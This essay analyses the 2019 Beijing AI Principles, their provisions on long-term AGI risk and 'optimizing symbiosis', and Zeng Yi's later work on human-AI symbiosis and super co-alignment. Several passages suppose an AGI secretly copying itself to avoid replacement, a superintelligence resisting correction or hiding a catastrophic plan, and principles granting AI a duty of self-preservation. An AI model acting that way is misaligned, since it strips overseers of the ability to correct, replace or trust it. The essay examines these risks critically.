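# The Beijing AI Principles on AGI, superintelligence and "optimizing symbiosis"

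## What are the Beijing AI Principles, and where did the two provisions come from?

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen voluntary principles for the research, development, use and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the city government, released them on 25 May 2019. Most cover topics common in other lists of the time, such as privacy, fairness and safety, but two are less usual. The last principle, "Long-term Planning", calls for research into the risks of AI that would match or surpass human beings. Another, "Harmony and Cooperation", invokes a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Close versions of both provisions appeared in a short paper that the lead drafter, the AI researcher Zeng Yi, had written with two colleagues five months earlier.

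### The academy and the document

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was only six months old when it published the Principles. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018) describes its founding on 14 November 2018, which the national minister of science and technology and the mayor of Beijing attended. Huang was a computer scientist at Peking University. BAAI describes itself as a non-profit research institute whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. The governments of Beijing and the city's Haidian district direct and support it. Ethics is a secondary part of its work, and it also builds large models. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, within three years the academy had a research team of more than 260 people and had built Wudao, a model with on the order of a trillion parameters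 (the numbers that training adjusts).

According to a note at the end of the official English text, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng led the drafting and BAAI led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes of automation and computing technology, and an industry alliance endorsed the principles the day they were released. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) mentions Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as firms involved in that alliance. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, listed the three companies as individual endorsers, which is a stronger tie than the official note supports.

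The Beijing AI Principles were released on 25 May. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) gives that date, and Xinhua's report of 26 May dates the unveiling to "Saturday", which was the 25th. TechNode and some later writers give 28 May, the day the text went up online.

The Chinese title of the Beijing AI Principles is 《人工智能北京共识》, literally "AI Beijing Consensus". This title is used in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a survey of AI ethics principles and governance technology in China. It is probably why the Principles are confused with UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), a separate document that came out of a conference in Beijing on 16–18 May that year.

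The fifteen principles fall into three groups. Seven are for research and development: do good, serve humanity, be responsible, control risks, be ethical, be diverse and inclusive, open and share. Three are for use and concern competent use, informed consent and training. The remaining five are for governance and include the two provisions, Harmony and Cooperation (second of the five) and Long-term Planning (last). The preamble lists "long-term planning" separately after governance, as though it had once been a heading of its own.

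The principles are not binding. The preamble presents them "as an initiative", and the text contains no penalty, deadline or duty to report. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue of 167 such documents, labels them a "Recommendation" rather than a binding agreement or a voluntary commitment. They were not a central government document, but it is less clear how much the state supported them. TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, had neither written nor endorsed the text, and guessed that the Ministry of Science and Technology had "very likely" approved it. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, went further in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, describing the principles as backed by the ministry and drafted in consultation with many parties.

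### Zeng Yi

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI. *Yi Zeng*, a Berggruen Institute profile from his time as a fellow there between 2018 and 2020, describes him as director of BAAI's Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance. Xinhua mistakenly called him "BAAI director" in 2019, when Huang ran the academy. Zeng also sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and so contributed to the eight National Governance Principles that the committee issued on 17 June 2019, some three weeks after the Beijing text. The two documents are separate but easily confused.

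He has since taken on several posts in AI safety. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, director of a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment", and a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He also helps develop AI as chief scientist of BrainCog, an open-source platform intended for general AI.

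### Four terms

The Beijing text has no definitions. The closest thing to a glossary is a later document, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). Zeng was one of its main drafters.

Zeng uses *augmented intelligence* to mean human intelligence extended by technology, such as through a brain-computer interface, a device that links brain signals to a machine. The risk therefore concerns a human being whom technology has changed. Readers elsewhere may expect a milder meaning. In 2017, for example, IBM described systems that "augment human intelligence", meaning software that helps people at work.

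*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that reaches the human level in all cognitive functions, and *superintelligence* (also ASI, artificial superintelligence) is AI that surpasses the human level in all of them. A machine that outdid every mathematician but had a poor grasp of people's feelings would therefore count as neither. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known definition, a superintelligence must greatly exceed humans, but only in "virtually all domains of interest".

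*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit human intentions and values. The word does not appear in the Beijing principles, though one of them is that AI research should "conform to human values". In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain why superintelligence makes alignment harder. A common method today is to have people rate a system's answers and train the system on those ratings. Once the system is much more intelligent than the raters, they can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, so their ratings are no longer useful for training.

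### The comparison of December 2018

By late 2018, companies, governments and professional bodies had published enough lists of AI principles to make comparing them useful. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 of them in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* to find out which concerns the lists shared and which each one left out. Thirteen came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, four from governments or their advisers, and ten from industry.

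They counted words. They chose ten topics (humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and "AGI/ASI") and assigned keywords to each by hand. They gave humanity eleven keywords, including "dignity" and "common good", and AGI/ASI three: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

Since a list might express the same thought in other words, they then widened the keywords with word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a vector, a long row of numbers, according to the words that usually surround it. Words with similar uses end up with vectors that point in similar directions. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

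cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value near 1 means that two words are used in similar ways. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score and kept only those above the first word that plainly meant something else. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". A list's coverage was the share of the ten topics it mentioned at least once.

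This method is reasonably good at finding topics that a set of principles omits, since a set with no word for AGI or superintelligence probably has little to say about them. It is poor at showing what the principles say about a topic, because one passing mention earns the same coverage as a page of argument, and a sentence dismissing superintelligence as fantasy would count as covering it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, noting that "race" can refer to an arms race or to racial bias, and that a low score may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than neglect.

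The method can also miss relevant provisions. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 and which were among the 27, end with two items on advanced AI. The method detects the last because it contains the word "superintelligence". The one before it demands strict control of systems that recursively improve themselves, a central worry in the literature on superintelligence, but contains none of the three keywords. If it had been the only item on advanced AI, the Asilomar principles might have been counted as not addressing the subject.

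The finding that most of the 27 sets did not cover AGI is therefore believable but rough. For example, the software company SAP's principles ranked tenth by number of keywords, thanks to long passages on fairness and privacy, but only joint fourteenth by topics, with AGI/ASI among the apparent gaps. One set covered all ten topics. So Gal overstated the matter when she called the Beijing text's long-term outlook "unique among other global principles". Such an outlook was rare in 2019, but the Asilomar principles had included one two years earlier.

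It is unclear whether the gap has closed since. The comparison became an online database. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a slide presentation to the German Ethics Council, reports that the database held at least 76 sets of principles by October 2020, and that none covered more than 70 per cent of a finer list of topics. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) puts the number at over 100 and includes "long-term responsibility" among ten themes on which the sets converge. But Younas derived the themes from an interpretive reading of the database's keywords and gives no counts, and a set can thoroughly cover long-term responsibility, such as responsibility for the climate, without mentioning AGI.

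### From the comparison to the Beijing text

Zeng and colleagues ended with three recommendations. One was that academia and industry should take safety more seriously, and the other two led to the provisions.

The first of these was "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI", under which they wrote of "long-term planning" and of preparing in advance for "potential risks". The fifteenth Beijing principle, published five months later, is titled "Long-term Planning", and its two sentences contain both "potential risks" and "strategic designs". The drafters added augmented intelligence, which was not among the 2018 keywords, but otherwise turned the recommendation into a principle. Enmeng Lu, the paper's second author, was also one of the main contributors to the Beijing text. If Gal is right about the consultation, other people may have shaped the wording, but the paper is by far the most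 likely source.

Less of the other recommendation, "From Human-centered to Harmonious Principle Design", survived in the Beijing text. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues objected that existing lists of principles centred on human benefit and did not consider that human society was heading for transformation. They wanted principles "considering both human and future AI as cognitive living systems". That idea is missing from the Beijing text, possibly because the document needed the signatures of two universities, two state institutes and an industry alliance. Only the word "harmony" remains, in a heading, along with the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" at the end of a sentence about international and institutional cooperation. The second of the fifteen principles, "For Humanity", is that AI research should serve humanity, which is the human-centred approach Zeng and colleagues had hoped to move beyond.

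Zeng's circle had already used the word "harmonious" in the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, the only entry from China among the 27 sets in the comparison. Zeng, who was also the comparison's first author, had led the work on these principles with support from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and their web address was on the same Institute of Automation server as his personal page. They covered eight of the ten topics, which put them joint seventh, but "without going through much of the details", and they ranked sixteenth by keywords.

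Their vocabulary outlasted them. In the 2020 slides, Zeng arranged rival visions of AI on a chart from "human centric" to "ecology/cosmos centric", with "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as a single entry. Another slide lists "Harmony (optimizing symbiosis)" as rooted in Confucian thought. Zeng, then, treated the two expressions as nearly interchangeable, and the Beijing provision uses one in its title and the other in its text.

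Zeng and his colleagues also applied the phrase "optimizing symbiosis" to more than people and machines. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, describes the database of principles with the sentence "Linking and synthesis are for Optimizing Symbiosis." There, the symbiosis is among sets of AI principles, each supplying what the others lack.

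## What do the two provisions say, and what do they ask of anyone?

### The wording of Long-term Planning

The Long-term Planning provision has two sentences in the official English text, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance hosts. Under the first, "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged". Under the second, "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will "always" benefit "society and nature".

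Neither sentence names a person or body that should do the encouraging or the considering, so no one in particular is responsible if the research never happens. A reader could take the sentences to mean the science ministry, which funds research, the AI companies, or BAAI itself. Only two of the fifteen principles place a duty on identifiable people, and neither is in the governance group. Under "Be Responsible", "researchers and developers of AI" should "take concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products, and under "Use Wisely and Properly", users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended. Since the other principles also leave out who should act, the omission in Long-term Planning is probably not a sign of special reluctance about AGI.

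The verbs are weak too. A ministry could encourage research on superintelligence by praising it in a speech, without funding or doing any. A company would have considered a long-term safety plan even if its directors discussed it and rejected it. Elsewhere in the governance group, the drafters wanted cooperation to be "actively developed" and revisions of AI regulations to be "actively considered", but they left out "actively" for strategic designs for the far future.

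Translation could explain some of this, but probably not much. The blogger greentfrapp worked from the Chinese original when it was new and, in *Beijing's AI Principles*, found no significant difference from the English apart from "some mistranslations". A named ministry or a deadline in the Chinese would have been a significant difference. The blogger also listed fifteen main themes of the document, from data security to job displacement, and AGI was not among them.

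*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI governance around the world, words the provision more firmly than the official English, which mentions only research and designs. The survey's version is "continuously making preventive and forecasting policy" on the risks of the three kinds of intelligence. Governments make most policy, and a preventive policy might stop a company from building something.

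The goal, by contrast, is absolute. AI must "always" be beneficial, with no allowance for cost or for small probabilities. Nobody could meet that standard for a new drug or an aircraft, let alone for a machine more intelligent than its makers. But the only duty is to consider strategic designs whose purpose is to ensure that benefit. The Beijing AI Principles do not say that people should hold off building superintelligence until they have a design that guarantees a good outcome, though someone who took "always" literally might conclude that. The National Governance Principles of the following month also use "always", but refer only to "increasingly advanced AI".

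The Beijing AI Principles also don't specify a point at which research should give way to restriction. That point could have been a capability, such as an AI system's ability to improve its own design, or a date for reviewing the findings. The document's one call for restraint is that people should take a "cautious attitude" to promoting applications that may have "huge impacts on human employment". It has no similar sentence about superintelligence, perhaps because unemployment seemed a nearer problem in 2019.

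The Principles also don't specify the risks. "Potential risks" might mean a machine that escapes human control, a government that uses one to rule by force, or something nobody had yet thought of. This is reasonable for a research agenda, since identifying the risks is part of the work, but it makes it hard to know when anyone has done enough.

Augmented intelligence is the oddest item in the provision. Zeng uses the term to mean a human being extended by technology, so it belongs beside AGI and superintelligence in a way that helpful software would not. One of Zeng's slides from 2020 groups all three as "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings" and marks two starting points, one machine and one human. The idea seems to be that a person can reach superintelligence by adding machinery, and a machine can by becoming more like a person. The danger would then lie in very great intelligence,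 whether it started as a human or a machine.

Including augmented people makes the research agenda harder. Engineers can test a dangerous AI system in isolation and switch it off, but doing either to a person with a brain implant would violate the dignity, freedom and autonomy that another of the fifteen principles, For Humanity, protects. It is also unclear whether such a person counts as an "AI system", the term the Beijing AI Principles use when discussing safety and control. Research on augmented people would need lawyers and doctors as much as computer scientists, and the Principles do not indicate what risks these people might pose.

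### Harmony and Cooperation

The Harmony and Cooperation provision is a single sentence about governance. It calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions to build a global "AI governance ecosystem". The aims are to avoid a "malicious AI race", to share experience of governing AI, and to deal together with AI's impact. The cooperating parties should pursue the third aim with a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". The provision does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

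The word "malicious" is puzzling because the race that worries many writers on AGI can happen without malice. Two careful laboratories, each afraid that the other will finish first, may both skip safety tests. On a strict reading, the provision doesn't cover that race, only something like an arms race or the sabotage of a rival. The drafters may have meant "harmful". In an earlier comparison of AI principles, Zeng and colleagues counted references to racing between researchers or nations under the topic of collaboration, which suggests that they saw a race as a failure to cooperate, whatever the motive.

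It is less clear who the parties to the symbiosis are. On one reading, they are institutions and countries. Zeng told Xinhua on the weekend of the release that he and his colleagues anticipated close cooperation among institutions and among countries, with the aim of "harmony and optimal symbiosis". The provision's grammar supports this reading, because AI appears as the thing whose impact the parties must cope with, which would be a strange way to describe one of the parties. The blogger greentfrapp, working from the Chinese, also took the heading to mean cooperation between fields and organisations.

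On the other reading, the parties are humans and machines. In her essay for Nesta, Gal writes that, according to Zeng, the phrase refers to the Chinese idea of harmony, in which living things develop together instead of competing, and is especially relevant to interactions between humans and machines. Gal paraphrased Zeng, so the emphasis on machines may be hers, but it fits his earlier writing. The 2018 comparison ended with a call for "harmonious" principles that would treat future AI as a living system. The word "symbiosis" also comes from biology, where it describes different species living closely together, so it suits humans and AI better than a ministry and a university.

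By November 2020 Zeng was using the phrase in both senses. One of his slides puts "Harmony (optimizing symbiosis)" above a list that runs from the self, the family and governments, through races and countries, to "Harmony between Human and AI". Another slide's title refers to optimizing symbiosis "for Human-AI Society", but its diagram shows different cultures looking for common views and reducing their differences. Here agreement among people appears to be how they reach a good life with machines. This is a sensible way to join the two readings, although it came eighteen months after the Beijing text.

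The institutional reading of the 2019 text is the stronger one. The universities and institutes that endorsed the document were endorsing a sentence about cooperation, and they could not have known from that sentence that they were also endorsing a view of AI as a partner. Gal's report is better evidence of what the lead drafter had in mind. The two are compatible, since a drafter can include a favourite phrase without everyone else accepting all that he means by it.

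The choice of reading affects what anyone would have to do. Under the institutional reading, a government or company could publish its experience of regulating AI, or agree with a rival on common safety tests, and outsiders could check whether it had done so. Under the human-machine reading, there were no such tasks in 2019. Gal wrote in the same Nesta essay that experts in China were debating how to apply harmony to AI, but that the concept had "not yet moved beyond discussions" into a more practical role.

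### Three neighbouring principles

Three of the other principles help narrow down what the two provisions can mean. The principle "For Humanity" makes the human-machine reading harder to defend. It says that AI research should "serve humanity" and conform to human values and "the overall interests of mankind", which describes AI serving people but not people serving AI. A mutually beneficial symbiosis would require AI systems to have interests that people could further, and the document mentions none. One could answer that AI serves humanity best when people live in harmony with it, but symbiosis would then be only a means to human benefit.

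For Humanity also helps define "beneficial" in Long-term Planning. Under For Humanity, people should respect human autonomy, so a superintelligence that kept everyone healthy and comfortable but made all their decisions for them would not count as beneficial. AI should also not "be used" to harm human beings. This wording covers a person who misuses a system, but not a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, because it would have no user. Only the general requirement to conform to human values would apply to it.

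Control Risks comes closer to addressing that danger. It calls for "continuous efforts" to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, and controllability is the property that people would be most likely to lose in a superintelligence. But the principle only calls for improvement, so a developer could comply by getting better at controlling its systems every year, even if their abilities grew faster and the danger increased. It sets no minimum level of control that a developer should have before proceeding. It also fits awkwardly with a symbiosis of humans and machines, unless that means a relationship in which one partner controls the other, as a farmer controls cattle.

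The Adaptation and Moderation principle explains more about Long-term Planning than either of these. Under it, governance measures should "match" the "development status" of AI, partly to avoid "hindering its proper utilization". Nobody had built AGI in 2019, so strict rules for it would not have matched that status, and research and strategic designs were about as much as the drafters could ask for without contradicting themselves. The same principle gives later governments a reason to go further, because it calls for "adaptive revisions" of principles, policies and regulations as AI changes. The drafters were concerned only about hindering "proper" uses, so they did not object to hindering dangerous ones.

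The document does not resolve a difficulty with this approach, which is that rules matched to the state of a technology come after the technology does. That may work for a faulty recommendation system, which its owner can repair once people complain. But if a superintelligence could resist correction from the day it began to operate, a later rule would be no use. The Long-term Planning provision could have made an exception by calling for some measures in advance. "Strategic designs" might include such measures, but the provision does not require them.

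### Was the long-term outlook unique?

Two of the 27 documents in the 2018 comparison are evidence against the claim in Gal's Nesta essay that the Beijing text was unique in its "forward-looking, hands-on approach and long-term outlook". The first is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has a group of five principles on "longer-term issues".

The Asilomar text is stronger in several places. It warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It also says that people must plan for the risks of AI, above all catastrophic or existential ones, and reduce them with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Effort should therefore be proportional to the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people, for example, is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The Beijing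 text calls for research but doesn't specify how much. The Asilomar text also says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The Beijing text has no condition on who may build it or why.

In other ways the two documents share the same faults. The Asilomar principles on long-term risk do not name anyone who must do the planning, and they set no stopping point. The Future of Life Institute supplied one only in September 2025, in a separate statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. People will disagree about what counts as consensus, but the statement at least sets conditions.

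The second counterexample is the Charter that OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a lower bar than Zeng's human level in every cognitive function. It also includes an actor and a trigger, the two things most obviously missing from the Beijing provision. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

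This promise was looser than it sounds, because OpenAI would itself have judged whether a rival was safety-conscious and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter is also a plan for building AGI, and it commits OpenAI to staying at the "cutting edge" of what AI can do. The Beijing drafters took no position on whether anyone should build AGI. Still, the Charter contains a long-term outlook in the ordinary sense, and the Beijing drafters could easily have read it. According to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), OpenAI published it in Chinese as well as English.

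Gal might be right if she meant the combination of a long-term outlook and a hands-on approach. But it is doubtful that this provision is hands-on, because it contains no step that anyone could carry out. TechNode complained that the whole document was "still lacking concrete steps for implementation". It did find more substance in the Beijing principles than in those released days earlier by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and it singled out the Beijing document's acknowledgement of AGI and superintelligence. A narrower claim, that such an acknowledgement was unusual in a document with a government behind it, is therefore plausible.

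Unlike the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter, the Beijing AI Principles treat augmented human beings as a source of risk and make benefit to nature a test of advanced AI. An AI that made everyone rich but ruined the seas would fail that test. These two details are more distinctive than the document's general outlook.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer keep its promise to step aside for a safer project. Even a precise commitment evidently doesn't guarantee what a company will do eight years later, but this one was specific enough for journalists to notice when OpenAI dropped it. It would be much harder to tell if the backers of the Beijing AI Principles lost interest in Long-term Planning.

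## What did Zeng Yi come to mean by symbiosis between humans and AI?

The Harmony and Cooperation provision did not make clear whether the symbiosis was between institutions or between humans and machines. In his later work, Zeng took it to be between humans and machines. By 2023 he was drafting duties that they would owe each other, and by 2025 he wanted them to work out their values together. Over the same years he became more worried that the machines might not fulfill their duties.

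### Harmony among whom?

In his 2020 slides for the German Ethics Council, Zeng traced harmony to the idiom 和衷共济, roughly "to pull together in a common cause". He attributed the idiom to a chapter of the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics, in which an adviser explains good government. He translated it as "Being on Noah's ark for a shared future". He set it alongside the Japanese *wa*, a peaceful unity in which members of a group put the community before their own interests, and the African philosophy of ubuntu, "I am because we are".

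These traditions differ on how much disagreement a community can tolerate. *Wa*, as Zeng described it, involves conformity, but another of his slides reads "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a saying of Confucius. For AI, conformity would mean that machines adopt human norms, while harmony with difference would let them have some values of their own.

All three ideas concern relations among people, and someone can hold them without wanting machines in the community. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, the political theorist Daniel Bell (2026) argues that Confucians should welcome AI when it gives people more time with those they love, as when a self-driving car lets a family talk on the way. But he thinks they should worry about robots that create an illusion of emotional attachment, and he suggests making robot caregivers ugly to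 prevent this. Bell does not discuss Zeng, but on his view harmony is a reason to keep AI a tool.

Zeng's slides set out three possible relationships with AI: tool, partner, and competitor or enemy. Only a partner can live in harmony with people in the sense he meant, since a tool has no interests to reconcile. He labelled the third relationship "Most Countries in Western Society", a crude generalisation for which the slide gives no evidence. He later used the scheme better, treating enmity as a danger for everyone rather than a Western attitude. According to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, an account of a lecture he gave in November 2025, AI might become any of the three, depending largely on how people choose to build it.

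### The Principles on Symbiosis

In January 2023 Zeng and his colleagues Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun wrote the Principles on Symbiosis, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance hosts. The Principles describe a "sustainable symbiotic society" with at least nine forms of life: humans, animals, plants, augmented humans, digital copies of humans, AGI, superintelligence, artificial animals and artificial plants. The drafters leave out present-day AI because they class it as lifeless, but they say AGI and superintelligence "have life". They don't argue for this claim, although many of the duties they give humans depend on it.

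Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to humans, and five to both. AI systems should have empathy, respect privacy and obey the law. Humans should respect the privacy of AI, avoid prejudice against it and adapt their laws to it. Both should help write the society's rules.

The hardest case is survival, where the principle is that humans should not threaten AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's own benefit unless those groups pose an "extreme existential risk" to humans. If AGI systems used so much electricity that household bills doubled, shutting them all down would help people, but the principle would forbid it because high bills do not threaten human existence. If a single AGI system robbed banks, a court could order its destruction, because the principle protects groups and another principle allows such legal decisions. If the AGI systems were preparing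 a plague that could kill everyone, humans could destroy them all.

In return, AGI and superintelligence must not harm humans or stand by while others harm them. They should protect their own existence, but only in ways that do not endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. So when both sides' survival is at stake, humans may act and the AI must yield, which favours humans more than the word "symbiosis" suggests.

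The exception for extreme risk may come too late. A superintelligence preparing a plague would have strong reason to hide it, and by the time people were sure, they might no longer be able to stop it. The duty of self-protection also raises a problem. Suppose a company wanted to replace an old AGI system with a better one, and the old system secretly copied itself to another server. The copy might endanger nobody's existence, so only the law would forbid it. Yet many safety researchers fear systems that evade their owners in order to survive.

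### Does intelligence bring altruism?

The Principles on Symbiosis give a reason to expect superintelligence to behave well. Their definition of superintelligence covers every cognitive function, so they infer that its empathy and altruism "will also likely far surpass humans".

This conflates understanding what another person feels with caring about them. Understanding is a cognitive skill, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at it, but caring is a matter of motivation. A fraudster who preys on widows needs to understand grief as well as a good priest does. Bostrom made the general point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), where his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, not that a superintelligence would be cruel. The drafters partly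 accepted this, since they also said that people should build empathy and altruism into AI, which would be unnecessary if altruism came with intelligence.

The drafters also warned that if humans cannot live in harmony with other forms of life, a more intelligent kind of life is less likely to live in harmony with humans. Zeng used ants to make the point in the 2025 lecture that Yenching Academy reported. He said that people who fear what superintelligence may do to them have rarely thought of protecting ants, over which they have overwhelming power.

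This is effective as a moral rebuke, but as a prediction it needs a mechanism by which human kindness to ants would lead a machine to be kind to people. The mechanism Zeng has suggested is that AI learns from records of what humans do. But a machine can learn that people are cruel to animals without becoming cruel itself, just as a historian can study massacres. The analogy also leaves out that ants did not build humans. Zeng and colleagues make this point in their 2025 paper on super co-alignment, in reply to Bostrom's similar comparison between humans and gorillas. They argue that gorillas have no effective way to shape human conduct, but people have a chance to shape superintelligence while they are making it.

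Zeng's confidence did not last long. In May 2023 he signed a statement that called for making it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported. Two months later, he told the UN Security Council's first debate on AI that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades, according to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He also suggested that humans might need to change how they treat other species.

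### Super co-alignment

In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, from 2023 or later, Zeng described a move from "risk prevention", which he called passive, to "optimizing symbiosis", which he called active. He still considered red lines (limits that nobody should cross) necessary, including one against humans giving up "meaningful and sufficient" control. But he wanted red lines for humans too, and asked whether human control could itself bring catastrophe. He also wrote that aligning AI with human values was "not enough" and that human values would have to change. The 2019 Beijing AI Principles had called only for AI to conform to human values.

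Zeng and colleagues turned this into a research programme in 2025 under the name "super co-alignment". It has an external half and an internal half. In the external half, automated tests look for places where a system's values depart from human ones, explain the cause and correct it. Humans set the limits and make the final decisions. The internal half is for what oversight would miss, and it goes in steps:

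1. The system develops a sense of self. It learns what its body or program can do, what its actions cause and what harms it.
2. It learns to tell itself from others and to infer what they think and feel. Psychologists call this theory of mind.
3. It acquires emotional empathy, so that another's distress produces something like distress in the system itself.
4. Because helping the other relieves that distress, it comes to help without an order. Moral intuition and then moral reasoning are supposed to grow from this.

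The order matters because the system uses its own experience as a model for other people's. If nothing counted as harm to the system, it would have no experience to draw on when it saw someone else in trouble.

Zeng and colleagues compare the process to "teaching a child" and argue that it must begin while people can still control AI. Bostrom gives a reason for this in *Superintelligence*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), where he warns that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The last stage, in which humans and AI design shared values together, would begin only after AI reaches the level of AGI. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Xia has proposed a similar move from value alignment to "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition.

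### Two small experiments

As early evidence for the internal half, Zeng and colleagues cite two studies from his own laboratory.

In the first, Zhao, Feng and colleagues built a network of simulated neurons with about 16,000 parameters (*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, 2024). An agent moved around a grid and turned from green to red when it met danger. The network learned to link red with its own "negative emotion" neurons, so those neurons also fired when a second agent turned red. This lowered a simulated dopamine signal, which recovered when the first agent helped the second. The first agent also earned 10 points for reaching its own goal and lost a point for every step, so a detour to help lowered its score.

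The researchers adjusted the agent's empathy by changing the percentage of emotion neurons that fired. At 95 per cent, the trained agent helped in every round. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine rounds out of ten, at 45 per cent in three to six, and at 10 per cent in none. The network's design stayed the same, so the difference in altruism came from the strength of one signal. An agent this simple can prove little about superintelligence, but the result fits the orthogonality thesis better than the hope of 2023.

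Empathy also made the agent easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues gave it a companion that sometimes faked distress, it made 63 pointless rescues and 124 real ones, and it reached its own goal in only four of ten trials. The problem was solved when the agent also checked whether the companion's surroundings were dangerous, though the researchers admit the faked distress was easy to detect.

The second study uses a famous story about Sima Guang, an eleventh-century Chinese statesman who as a boy smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) put an agent in a grid with vats, some of which held a trapped person. The task rewarded the agent for reaching a goal quickly but not for rescuing anyone.

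The agent had another source of motivation. It kept a set of *N* imaginary scoring schemes, each of which assigned random points to moves around the grid, and learned how many points it could collect from any position. Someone who can move freely can score well under most schemes, but someone stuck in a vat cannot. The agent knew this from having been stuck itself. It then applied the same estimates, *Q*, to the other person's position *s*, and compared each action *a* with doing nothing (∅):

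Empathy reward = (1/*N*) Σ [*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)]

If a trapped person's prospects averaged 2 points and smashing the vat would raise them to 7, smashing it would earn a reward of 5. A separate penalty discouraged needless damage.

When the trapped person was out of the agent's way, the agent never rescued them with the task reward alone, but did so 99.8 per cent of the time with the full method. When an empty vat blocked the shortest route, the agent nearly always went around it. When the occupied vat was on the route, the agent with the task reward alone rescued the person 98.7 per cent of the time, because it was taking a shortcut. An observer who had seen only that test would have thought the agent was kind. This supports Zeng and colleagues' argument that behaviour is a poor guide to values.

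The altruism in both experiments was less spontaneous than the papers' language suggests. In both, the researchers added a reward for relieving another's trouble and made it large enough to outweigh the agent's own task. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their grid was too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding morality. Their mechanism still improves on a rule such as "rescue people from vats", because the agent worked out for itself that being trapped was bad. It is unknown whether this would work for harms that are harder to recognise, such as humiliation.

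### Is a machine with a self safer?

Zeng and colleagues also make a philosophical argument for giving AI a self. They accept Descartes's inference "I think, therefore I am" but reject "you think, therefore you are", and conclude that people cannot establish from outside that a machine thinks. They hold that a machine can think only if it has a sense of self, that understanding comes from thinking, and that knowing good from evil comes from understanding. For the last step they draw on the sixteenth-century Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that conscience knows good and evil. They argue that training on human data puts both good and evil into an AI system, and that training it on human ratings cannot teach it to know the difference.

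The claim that thinking needs a self is the weakest part of the argument. Descartes inferred his own existence from his thinking, which does not show that a sense of self must come first. The vat experiment also counts against the claim, because Tong and colleagues' agent rescued people even though it had only a record of its own experience and nothing like self-awareness. Perhaps engineers could get much of the benefit of empathy without building a machine that cares about its own survival.

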